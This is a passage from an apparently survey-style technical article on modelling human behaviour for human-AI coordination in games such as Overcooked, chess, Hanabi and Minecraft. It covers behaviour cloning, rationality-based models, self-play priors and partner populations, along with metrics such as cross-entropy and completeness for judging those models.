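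The method also requires people to be close to optimal, and Laidlaw and Dragan accept that it may fail when they aren't. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) tested this assumption by fitting GPS devices to drivers' cars in Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks. Only 13.5% of commuting trips followed the fastest route exactly, but across all trips, about half took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer. Most drivers lost very little time, although five minutes isn't trivial when the average commute there is 24 minutes.

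These findings favour the policy distribution over Boltzmann rationality. In the commuter example, Boltzmann rationality makes a route that takes 30 seconds longer than the best one almost as likely as the best, so travel times barely help predict which of the two a driver will take. Watching the driver for a few days helps much more. Zhu and Levinson also found that many people use several routes between the same two places, so the example's 90% habit is probably too strong for them.

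A computed model can also leave out the route a person takes. Many route-choice models start with a list of plausible routes and assign probabilities only to those. Zhu and Levinson tested four common ways of generating such lists on 657 trips from home to work, and the lists missed most of the routes people had taken.

Habits can change, too. Larcom, Rauch and Willems, in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a strike on the London Underground that forced many commuters to try new routes. Some never went back, which suggests that their old routes hadn't been the best available. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, so poor information seems to have been part of the problem. A model that assumes each person keeps the same policy would have confidently predicted a return to the old routes after the strike, and would have needed several more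 days of observation to learn the new ones.

The Minecraft study shows how badly goal-based models can predict people even when the goal is known exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two such models with the plan of the house in view. One used a reinforcement learning method called PPO in a form that approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero. They compared these with clones trained on 18 recorded episodes from five people, and with clones that also search through possible moves. The table shows how well each model predicted people building alone, and how much of a house it built by itself:

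| Model | Cross-entropy | House built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Best clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Best clone with search | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The PPO model scored worse than a model that gave each of the game's more than 20,000 possible actions the same probability, which would score about 9.9. Both goal-based models built about three times as fast as people in the first three minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test the policy distribution in Minecraft, so the main evidence for it is still its results in Overcooked.

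### Better accounts of human error

Several researchers have kept the assumption that people pursue a simple goal and tried to explain better how they fall short of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know exactly how good each option is. Such a person would sometimes choose a worse route at random but would always know which route was worse, whereas some of the London commuters seem to have been mistaken about this.

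One response is to let β vary. Lerner proposes a separate value for each state, so that a model could treat the same cook as reliable at fetching onions and clumsy in a crowded corridor. He planned to compare this with the policy distribution on Overcooked recordings but did not run the experiments. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a related idea to people who compare pairs of answers from a language model. It adjusts β so that judgements count for less when a cognitive bias has probably distorted them. Both approaches can represent a person as less reliable in some cases, but lowering β only spreads the probability more evenly over the options, so it can't make a model predict that someone will take the same wrong turn every day.

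Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, give simulated humans physical limits. In their game, two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The simulated players pursue the game's ordinary reward, but they see the screen 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, take about another 70 milliseconds to act, and then need 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before the next action. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each simulated player learns to fly as well as possible under its own limits, so hesitation and late corrections appear without anyone programming them in.

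Simmons and colleagues report preliminary evidence that these players behave more like people than unconstrained agents do. Agents trained with these players matched the strongest alternatives when paired with unfamiliar simulated partners, but the study with human players has not yet been done. The delays and thresholds come from decades of laboratory research on human reaction times and perception. Reaction times have little to do with why a commuter keeps taking a slower route, so a model of commuters would need different limits, which researchers would have to work out.

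## Replacing most or all human data with computed behaviour

Simmons and colleagues had to know which human limits mattered in their game before they could build them into a simulated player. A researcher who doesn't know which limits matter can first train a flexible network to play well by self-play, then use a small set of recordings to teach it how human play differs from good play. Some researchers use no recordings and train AI partners entirely in simulation.

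### A clone with a head start

Instead of spending recordings on the basics of cooking, Yang and colleagues start from a network that can already cook. Their method, the optimal behaviour prior, assumes only that people's play is closer to optimal than to random. It has four steps:

1. Train a network by self-play in kitchens drawn at random from a very large set, until it plays well in almost any of them.
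2. Copy its weights into a second network of the same design.
3. Continue training the copy by behaviour cloning on recordings of people.
4. Train an AI partner by reinforcement learning alongside the resulting human model, again in random kitchens.

The set contains about 10¹³ floor plans, which all fit a seven-by-five grid and differ in where the walls, pots and dispensers are. Self-play used about 1.5 million of them, or one in seven million, over 600 million timesteps.

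Copying the weights works as a prior because cloning changes them gradually. Yang and colleagues stop training when the error on held-out recordings begins to rise. With few recordings this happens early, so the network keeps much of its original behaviour. They also tried freezing every layer except the last. This treats the self-play network's representation of a kitchen as certainly correct, and lets the recordings change only how the network maps that representation to an action.

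A simpler model, with invented numbers, shows what the head start is worth. Suppose a cook holding an onion faces a pot that has room, and real players drop the onion in 60% of the time and wait 40% of the time. One model starts by giving each of the six actions a probability of 1/6. Another starts from computed behaviour, with 0.95 for "interact" and 0.01 for each other action. Let the starting point count for as much as ten observations. After ten real choices, the probability of an action is then:

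(10 × starting probability + number of times observed) / 20

If the ten choices were six drops and four waits, the models end up here:

| Starting point | Drop the onion | Wait | Each other action | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.383 | 0.283 | 0.083 | 1.080 |
| Computed | 0.775 | 0.205 | 0.005 | 0.787 |

The lowest possible cross-entropy here is 0.673. The model with the random start still gives a third of its probability to moves that nobody makes.

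### A test without people

Yang and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated human, which is a planning program. At each timestep it picks the next job, plans how to do it and takes the first step of the plan, except that half the time it waits instead. Two copies played one game together in each of 40 kitchens. The researchers trained the models on half of these games and used the other half to decide when to stop training. They then tested the models in five more kitchens, chosen to range from easy to hard.

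A plain clone trained on the same games earned no reward in any of the five kitchens. It completed the first few jobs but got stuck before delivering a soup. The clone that started from self-play delivered soups, and its score was much closer to the simulated human's, although the two clones had almost the same cross-entropy. Freezing the early layers helped a little, mainly in the harder kitchens. The self-play agent scored far above the simulated human, partly because it never waits.

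Plain cloning's score of zero is surprising, since Carroll and colleagues' clones could cook. But those clones had hand-designed inputs and a separate network for each kitchen. Here a single network had to work from the full game state, in kitchens it had not been trained on.

The researchers also trained AI partners with each human model and paired them with the simulated human. Partners trained with the pre-trained clones scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. They tended to stay out of the simulated human's way, while the self-play agent often forced it to change course. Partners trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent, the opposite of what Carroll and colleagues had found. Training with a human model that never finishes a soup seems to work less well than training with one that plays too well.

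### When people are far from the computed behaviour

The choice of simulated human may have favoured the method. Apart from its pauses, the simulated human is an efficient planner, so a network that already plays well has little to learn except to wait half the time. Yang and colleagues argue that there is no special advantage, because the simulated human scores far below optimal, but a player who makes all the right moves at half speed also gets a low score. In preliminary experiments, they found similar results with two other simulated humans that sometimes took a wrong step or fetched an onion from a more distant dispenser. These errors were random, so the experiments did not test the mistakes that a person makes consistently.

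The counting model shows the effect of such a mistake. Suppose everyone takes the right-hand route to the onions, although the left one is shorter and the computed policy gives the right-hand route a probability of only 0.01. After ten observations, the model with the computed start gives that route a probability of 0.505, compared with 0.583 for the model with the random start. After 100 observations, the figures are 0.910 and 0.924. A wrong prior therefore means that the model needs more data, but enough data will correct it. In a kitchen with no recordings, the error remains unless the network generalises the habit from similar kitchens.

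The assumption that people are closer to optimal than to random can also be false. In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, one of the goal-based models predicted people worse than a uniform guess. A clone copied from that model would start further from people, as measured by cross-entropy, than a clone with random weights. It might still learn faster, because it could already tell a finished wall from an unfinished one. Yang and colleagues suggest trying starting points closer to human behaviour, such as the maximum-entropy policies behind Boltzmann rationality.

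### Starting from a psychological theory

Where psychologists have studied a type of decision closely, the computed behaviour can include people's known errors. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for choices between gambles. For example, most people would refuse a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $100, although accepting and refusing are both worth zero on average.

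They used a theory called BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools. It predicts that a person will choose gamble A over gamble B if:

(difference in estimated average payoff) + (difference from the sampling tools) + random error > 0

The sampling tools stand for four tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, paying special attention to whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret.

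Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 gambling problems and used BEAST to predict what share of people would choose each option. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions, then continued training it on real choices, making only very small adjustments so that it didn't lose what it had learned from BEAST.

The first test came from a 2015 competition to predict human choices, which had only 90 problems, 30 of them reserved for testing. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing an option, multiplied here by 100:

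| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, human data only | 7.39 |
| BEAST | 0.99 |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.88 |
| Best earlier mix of BEAST and machine learning | 0.70 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human data | 0.53 |

An error of 0.53 means predictions were typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 27 for the ordinary network. On a larger competition dataset from 2018, the pre-trained network had an error of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for the competition winner.

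Scores on so few problems can vary a lot by chance, so Bourgin and colleagues collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 new problems. With only 1% of the training data, or about 100 problems, the pre-trained network was typically off by 13 percentage points and a randomly initialised one by 20. The gap shrank as they added data. With the full training set, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.945 and 0.947, although the pre-trained network took less time to train. The comparison slightly favours the pre-trained network, because the researchers drew the new problems from the set they had used for pre-training, so it had already learned the theory's answers to the test problems, though not people's.

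Using this kind of prior partly avoids the objection to assuming optimal behaviour, since BEAST already describes several ways in which people depart from it. But BEAST builds on decades of research into one narrow type of decision, and there is no comparable theory of how people cook or drive. Bourgin and colleagues leave open whether a simpler theory would have worked as well.

### Search that stays close to a clone

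Computation can also improve a clone after it has learned from people. Clones often play worse than the people they copy, and searching ahead for better moves fixes some of their mistakes. But an ordinary search makes a clone play less like a person, which is why adding one to Maia made its predictions of human moves less accurate.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, limit how far the search can go. The KL in the title is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Search of this kind looks for the policy with the highest value after subtracting λ times its divergence from the clone. If Q(a) is the value that the search finds for action a, the solution is:

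π(a) ∝ clone(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

When the clone gives every action the same probability, this is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, the clone's probabilities replace the equal starting weights, so to be likely, an action has to be both good and something people tend to do.

Suppose a clone gives three chess moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the search estimates the chance of winning after each at 20%, 60% and 70%. If λ is 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.40, 0.58 and 0.02. The second move becomes the most likely, while the third, which is the best, remains unlikely because people rarely play it. Lowering λ to 0.1 changes the probabilities to 0.03, 0.91 and 0.06, and a very large λ leaves the clone's original probabilities almost unchanged.

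Jacob and colleagues applied the idea to chess, Go and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Yang and colleagues credit this work with producing more realistic human models. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it in Hanabi, using the search to turn a clone into a human model that covers a range of skill levels. They then trained an AI partner with this model, adding a penalty to keep the partner's play human-like. During games with people, the partner also searched ahead while staying close to its trained policy, which helped in situations its training hadn't covered.

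In one large experiment, this AI did better than human experts when playing with unfamiliar people of mixed ability. In another, experts played repeatedly with this AI and with one trained as a best response to an ordinary clone, and this AI did better. Both experiments used real players, unlike the test by Yang and colleagues.

In the Minecraft study, adding search to the best clone made it about as productive as a person, with little loss of accuracy. But search saves less human data than the optimal behaviour prior, because it needs a reasonable clone to start from. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which uses a large set of recorded Hanabi games to build human proxies, still calls for techniques that make better use of limited human data. Yang and colleagues propose combining search with the optimal behaviour prior, so that a clone pre-trained by self-play guides the search.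 They also think such a clone might play well enough without search.

### Partners of different habits and skills

An AI meant to work well with people may not need a human model. Carroll and colleagues had doubted that training with varied artificial partners could replace training with a clone, but their population contained only three agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried a much larger population in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

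The researchers trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting weights. Separately trained agents may settle on different conventions, such as whether two cooks who meet in a corridor each pass on the left or on the right. The researchers saved each agent before training, when it earned half its final reward, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners ranging from useless to expert. They then trained a new agent with all 96, keeping the partners fixed so that the new agent had to adapt to them. They called this method fictitious co-play.

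The unfinished partners turned out to be essential. This table shows how many soups the agent and its partner delivered per game, on average:

| Partners used in training | With a human proxy | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| All three stages, varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

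The number of partners mattered less. The average with the human proxy rose from 8.4 soups with four self-play agents to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off.

In the user study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from an ordinary population or an agent trained with a clone (p < .001 for each). Participants also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047). It moved around more than the other agents in most kitchens, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

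These results weaken the case for cloned training partners, but the clone in this study was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and divided the data between the training partner and the human proxy. They report results comparable to those of Carroll and colleagues, better in three kitchens and worse in two. An agent trained with a better human model might have performed better. The study also used some human data indirectly, since the researchers used the proxy to help decide which agents to test with people.

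Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce poor partners if people approach a task in a way that the reward doesn't capture. A more complex game might also need an unrealistically large number of training partners. They suggest combining varied partners with cloned ones.

### Partners with different preferences

Every partner in fictitious co-play pursues the game's reward, even if badly. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, designed a kitchen in which this causes problems. Players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better choice. All the self-play partners learned to make only onion soup. When a person preferred tomatoes, the agent trained with those partners kept dropping onions into the tomato soup, which made it worthless.

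Yu and colleagues therefore gave some of the training partners hidden rewards of their own. Each hidden reward is a weighted sum of events in the game:

hidden reward = w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

An event might be picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The researchers chose the weights for these events at random and trained each biased partner alongside an agent that pursued the real reward. They discarded partners whose events were too similar to those of others. Ordinary partners made up half of the final set of 36, and the AI cook then trained with the whole set.

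Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that doesn't adapt to its partner, there is a hidden reward that can produce it. Lerner's warning about rewards that can explain anything applies here too, but this flexibility does less harm when the aim is to generate varied partners than when it is to predict one person. There are far too many possible rewards to try them all, so they limited the rewards to a short list of events.

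Yu and colleagues' agent earned 278 points when paired with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while three agents trained with unbiased partners earned between 16 and 23. It had little or no advantage when paired with cloned human proxies in the original kitchens. The researchers attribute this to the clones, which reproduced only a small part of the variety in real people's games.

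They then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and the new agent was the clear favourite. When the volunteers tried to score as highly as possible, it did about as well as the others in two simple kitchens and significantly better in Counter Circuit. In a new kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that added tomatoes to a pot someone had started filling with them, and it lost almost nothing when people chose onions.

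Choosing the list of events takes knowledge of the game, so this method requires some of the manual design that critics dislike in imitation learning. A researcher who didn't think to include events involving tomatoes would never produce a partner that prefers tomatoes. Yu and colleagues suggest learning the rewards instead, or using human data to decide which rewards are plausible.

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

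An agent that has learned to work with 96 partners can still fail when the pot is in a different place. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single agent by self-play, with no other partners, across a wide variety of kitchens. An agent trained in only one kitchen can rely on a fixed routine, such as going to the third square from the left and pressing "interact". No such routine works across random kitchens, so the agent has to learn more general ways to make soup and keep out of its partner's way.

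Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls from one of the five original Overcooked kitchens, places the equipment at random and sometimes rotates the result. The researchers kept the five originals out of training and compared the new agent with fictitious co-play and with E3T, a method that adds randomness to one partner during self-play and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. In 100 new kitchens, the agents trained by those two methods in a single kitchen scored nothing, while the agent trained across many kitchens could still cook. These 100 kitchens came from the same generator as its training kitchens, so the equipment was arranged in new ways but the walls were familiar.

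In the user study, 80 people played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens had never practised in either, yet it did better than a fictitious co-play agent trained in the kitchen being tested (p < .001). The E3T agent, which had also practised in that kitchen, scored higher than the cross-kitchen agent. But people rated the cross-kitchen agent better on a combination of seven measures, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was. It also collided with them less often than any other agent did. Jha and colleagues suggest it may score lower because it goes along with people even when their plan is poor.

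More training in one kitchen made the agent better with unfamiliar partners there, but worse in new kitchens. Training in many kitchens also doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well with every partner. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a simpler game in which there are two goals and both players must go to the same one. Agents trained across environments performed well when the goals moved, but did worse with unfamiliar partners, apparently because each agent had developed its own conventions.

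Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They trained several self-play agents across random kitchens and saved versions of each from early, middle and late in training. They then trained a new agent with these saved versions as partners, also across random kitchens. They also trained it to predict the next state of the game from the game so far and its own next action. Without this extra task, it did worse with unfamiliar AI partners. When both the partner and the goals in the two-goal game were unfamiliar, the new agent earned about twice as much as an agent trained only on varied environments.

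In Overcooked, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in either the Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring kitchen. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including the one trained with Jha and colleagues' method, although it had not trained in either kitchen. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The comparison didn't include E3T, which had the highest score in Jha and colleagues' study, so it doesn't establish which method is best in a familiar kitchen.

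The variety of kitchens and the prediction task are more likely explanations for the agent's success than the variety of its partners. On a measure of how much policies differ, those partners scored 0.299, about the same as the partners used for fictitious co-play (0.309) and well below those of another method in the study (0.429).

### What these agents can predict about people

An agent trained in these ways can cooperate with people without predicting them. A policy for driving well among other cars, for example, doesn't give a collision-warning system the probability that another driver will brake. A researcher also can't use such an agent as a simulated person.

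Zhang and colleagues' agent is a partial exception. It predicts the next state of the game, including its partner's position, so the researchers could work out which way it predicted the partner would move. Although it had trained only with artificial partners, it predicted real people's movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, which suggests that skilled players are easier to predict. The agent's internal state also gave a rough indication of how much experience people had with the game, but Zhang and colleagues say it captures general skill rather than a partner's specific intentions. Beating chance is a low standard in a game where people spend much of their time standing still, and the researchers didn't compare these predictions with a clone's.

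The artificial training partners might predict people better than the agent that trained with them. The 96 partners in fictitious co-play, for example, could serve as a small version of Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over policies, updated as a person plays. But if none of the 96 has the person's habits, the update will favour whichever partner is closest, even if it is a poor match. The partners built by Yu and colleagues could also provide evidence about what someone wants, because the hidden reward of each is known. Yu and colleagues did not try this, and list inferring what kind of partner the agent is playing with as future work.

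## How to tell whether a human model is good

Researchers who disagree about human models often judge them by different tests. The Maia papers measure how often a model picks the move a person played. Strouse and colleagues trained partners without human data and counted the soups those partners delivered with real people. That count does not measure how well the people's actions could be predicted. Yang and colleagues also let a model play whole games and checked whether it earned about as much as the person it copied.

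A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues applied all three to the same eight models. The best clone predicted people slightly better than the version with search. But after 20 minutes the clone had built only 71% of a house, compared with 91% for the version with search and 95% for people.

For the third test, the researchers trained an assistant with each human model and then paired that assistant with every other human model for 100 episodes. The clones with search seemed to produce the best assistants, judged by how much of the house the pair finished and how few actions the simulated person had to take. So the most accurate predictor was not the best model to train with. However, the ranking might have been different if the assistants had been paired with real people.

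### Low cross-entropy from predicting "wait"

A model's cross-entropy can reveal little about whether it can do the task. Of the three clones that Yang and colleagues trained, the plain one had the lowest, and so best, cross-entropy in the test kitchens, at 1.60, but it never delivered a soup. The clone that started from self-play delivered soups but had a cross-entropy of 1.70, or 1.61 with its early layers frozen.

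The explanation lies in how often people do nothing. Overcooked runs too fast for most players to do something useful at every timestep, and the simulated human in this study waited on about 55% of them. Suppose a player waits on 55% of timesteps and otherwise takes the one step that continues the current job. Four invented models would score as follows, in nats, the unit of cross-entropy when the logarithms are natural:

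| Model | "Wait" | The right step | Each other action | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses uniformly | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.79 |
| Knows only how often people wait | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Knows the game but rarely waits | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 1.44 |
| Knows both | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.69 |

The second model's score is −(0.55 × log 0.55 + 0.45 × log 0.09). It gives the same six probabilities in every situation, regardless of where the pots are, so if it played it would move around aimlessly between pauses. The third model would cook at almost full speed, yet it scores slightly worse.

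If Yang and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, all three of their clones predicted the simulated human worse than the second model would have. The second model would have scored 1.50 even if the simulated human had waited only half the time.

Yang and colleagues found the problem by splitting the timesteps into those where the simulated human waited and those where it acted. On the waits, the plain clone had a lower loss than the simulated human's own policy, which means it gave waiting too much probability. The clones that started from self-play were closer to the simulated human there. Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions for a similar reason when they tested their policy distribution. But removing them also hides whether a model predicts when people pause, so it's better to report results for both waits and actions.

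### Why reward can mislead too

Matching a person's reward doesn't show that a model is good, even though it seems a stricter test because a model has to get through a whole game to earn anything. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that memorised its training games would earn exactly what the players earned. It could replay a recorded game move by move, but it would fail as soon as its partner did something new.

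A model can also reach a human score by playing in an inhuman way. Before their main experiment, Yang and colleagues adjusted their planning program to recordings of real people in several ways. One version matched only how often people waited, which gave it a 50% chance of waiting at each timestep. Another aimed to match people's reward and came closer to it, with a reward fraction of 0.81 compared with 0.63 for the first. But it chose to wait only 4% of the time, and its wrong steps and poor choices of job offset its speed. It predicted real people's actions worse than a uniform guess, with a cross-entropy of 3.19 compared with 1.79 for the guess and 1.62 for the first version.

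A model of human play that matches people's scores, pauses and division of work is more convincing than one that matches only their scores, especially if it does so with new partners.

### Testing with cloned people

Testing an AI partner with real people is slow, and the results are noisy. In preliminary experiments with people for *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), differences between players hid the differences between agents unless the sample was huge. Researchers therefore often use human proxies, which are usually models trained by behavioural cloning.

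Yu and colleagues based their criticism of cloned proxies on a comparison of the clones' games with recordings of human games. They measured the share of onions and the share of deliveries that each player handled. In all three kitchens they examined, the clones covered only part of the human range. If no clone ever leaves all the deliveries to its partner, a test with those clones can't show how an agent copes with a person who does.

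Testing agents with human proxies instead of real people can change which agent looks best. In Counter Circuit, Yu and colleagues' agent, which had trained with partners pursuing hidden rewards, averaged 107 points with the proxies, while its closest rival, trained with a more varied form of fictitious co-play, averaged 110. With real people, the new agent scored 157 and the rival 136, a difference of about one soup per game. The error was in the other direction in Asymmetric Advantages, where the new agent scored 11 points more than that rival with the proxies but about the same with people, perhaps because the teams had already reached the highest possible score there.

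These figures come from only about a dozen people per kitchen. When the AI played with people, Yu and colleagues also slowed it down by adding seven idle steps before each of its actions, so the two tests differed in the AI's speed as well as its partner.

The training partner and the proxy can also share flaws if they come from the same data. Carroll and colleagues trained them on separate halves of the recordings, so the AI was not tested with the same model it had practised with. But both halves came from the same kitchens and the same pool of players, and both clones used the same network design and hand-designed features. If the features omit something that affects people's behaviour, neither clone will account for it.

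Knott and colleagues saw a related effect. Their proxies were ten clones and ten planning programs with adjustable habits, such as how far ahead to plan. AI partners trained with a mixture of clones and planners scored much higher with these proxies than partners trained only with clones. The researchers think this is most likely because the proxies were also a mixture of clones and planners.

The two groups did about equally well on another set of tests, which Knott and colleagues wrote by hand. Each test puts the AI in a situation where the right response is obvious. In one, the AI's partner stops moving, and the AI has to take over the partner's jobs. No agent trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of these tests. Starting some training games from situations in the human recordings helped agents pass more tests, but their scores with the proxies stayed the same or fell.

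Researchers could test human models in a similar way, by putting people and models in the same unusual situations and comparing what they do. For example, they could check whether a clone responds as people do to a partner who stops moving, which may rarely happen in an ordinary game.

### Simulated customers

Many developers of AI agents now face the same problem with conversations, because they test their agents on language models that play the part of a user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted. The benchmark's automatic scores were unrelated to the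 quality that people perceived, so a simulator that reproduced those scores perfectly could still be wrong about whether customers were satisfied.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested simulated users against people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than the people. Each polite message could pass for a real customer's, so a test that scores one message at a time may miss the difference. It becomes clear over a whole conversation, when the simulated customer never gets annoyed or leaves out something the agent needs to know.

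### The noise ceiling

As the chess results showed, people's inconsistency limits how accurate even a perfect model can be. This limit, the noise ceiling, is the best score any predictor could reach from the available inputs. For the invented player who waits 55% of the time, it is a cross-entropy of 0.69. Without knowing the ceiling, we can't tell whether a score of 1.41 is close to the best possible or could be much better.

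Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn this into a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

A model that does no better than a simple baseline scores 0%, and one that reaches the best achievable accuracy scores 100%. One example uses 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The baseline, which predicted that people would value a lottery at its average payoff, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people treating gains and losses differently and misjudging probabilities, had an error of 67.38.

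To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts the average answer other people gave to the same lottery. Its error was 65.58, compared with 67.38 for prospect theory. Prospect theory's completeness is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. Most of its remaining error comes from people giving different answers to the same question. By contrast, the best model the team tested of how people make up "random" coin flips was only 24% complete, so much more could be discovered from the same inputs.

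The simulated human in Yang and colleagues' Overcooked study waits or follows its plan with equal probability, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is about log 2, or 0.69. With a cross-entropy of 1.60, the plain clone achieves only 17% of the possible improvement over uniform guessing, a measure called completeness. The clone that started from self-play scored 1.70, or 8%, and a clone trained on games in the test kitchen itself scored 1.10, or 63%. Noise therefore explains little of the first two clones' error. But completeness keeps cross-entropy's misleading ranking, which puts the clone that never delivered a soup above one that did.

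Estimating the ceiling for real people is harder because a lookup table needs many answers to each question, and most situations in a kitchen or a chess game occur too rarely to provide them. Completeness also depends on which situations the researchers choose. Fudenberg and colleagues found that one model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another set, in which one option looked much better than the rest.

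The ceiling also depends on what information the model is given. For the commuters who each follow their habitual route on 90% of days, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.98 if the model is given only how common each habit is, and 0.39 if it is given the individual's habit. A clone with no memory could therefore be 100% complete by the first standard and still predict much worse than a model that uses a week of each driver's past routes.

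### Good predictions before fitting

A model can score well just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. Fudenberg and colleagues could not tell whether this was why prospect theory did well on the lotteries. A follow-up, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits invented behaviour. A model that fits real behaviour well but invented behaviour badly has captured some regularity in how people behave.

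In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) tests how well theories predict before they are fitted to the data, using parameter values drawn from the range that earlier researchers consider plausible. On lotteries over gains, prospect theory achieved 66% of the completeness it had after fitting. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than they expected, achieved only 3% of its own.

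This kind of test matters for human models because the main claimed advantage of goal-based models is that they need few or no recordings. A test that supplies plenty of recordings would favour a model trained to imitate them.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the rival approaches fairly, researchers would need to test them on the same people and tasks:

- Every model should receive the same inputs, including the person's earlier actions. Otherwise the test may only show that memory helps.
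- Researchers should report cross-entropy separately for pauses and other actions, next to the score of a model that knows only how common each action is. Where people face the same situation often enough, they should estimate the ceiling too.
- Each model should play whole games with several unfamiliar partners. Researchers can then compare its pauses, routes and division of work with people's, as well as its score.
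- Researchers should train an AI partner with each model, using the same algorithm and amount of practice, and test it with real people who did not supply the recordings. Good predictions don't guarantee a good partner, and some wrong predictions do no harm because they wouldn't change the partner's best plan.
- All of this should be repeated with no human data, a little and a lot, in both familiar and new environments.

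The Minecraft comparison comes closest, but it used recordings of very few people and left out the policy distribution and clones that start from self-play.

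## What human data cost and how much a model needs

Testing a model on a little and a lot of human data requires defining both amounts, and in Overcooked both are small. Carroll and colleagues kept less than four hours of recorded play in total for their five kitchens. But playing time is only part of what the data require, and most of the rest is needed again for each new kitchen.

### From an empty kitchen to a trained clone

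Carroll and colleagues first had to build a two-player web version of the game. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk and aimed for games of about 1,200 timesteps, or three minutes. They discarded games that ended early or had very low scores. The score cut-off was roughly what one person could earn alone. In Forced Coordination a lone player can't serve any soup, so the cut-off there must have been a judgement call.

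| Kitchen | Lowest score kept | Recordings kept | Paired play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 | 48 minutes |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 | 51 minutes |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 | 48 minutes |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 | 36 minutes |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 | 45 minutes |

The researchers gave each clone half of a kitchen's recordings and set aside 15% of that half to check the fit. In Cramped Room, that left each clone with about 16,000 examples of a state and the action that followed, from eight pairs of people. They trained each clone five times from different random starting weights and picked one by hand.

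Removing low scores excludes people who had stopped playing, but it also excludes pairs who were trying and never learned to play well. An assistant will meet people like that, and a clone trained on the filtered recordings has little data for predicting what they will do.

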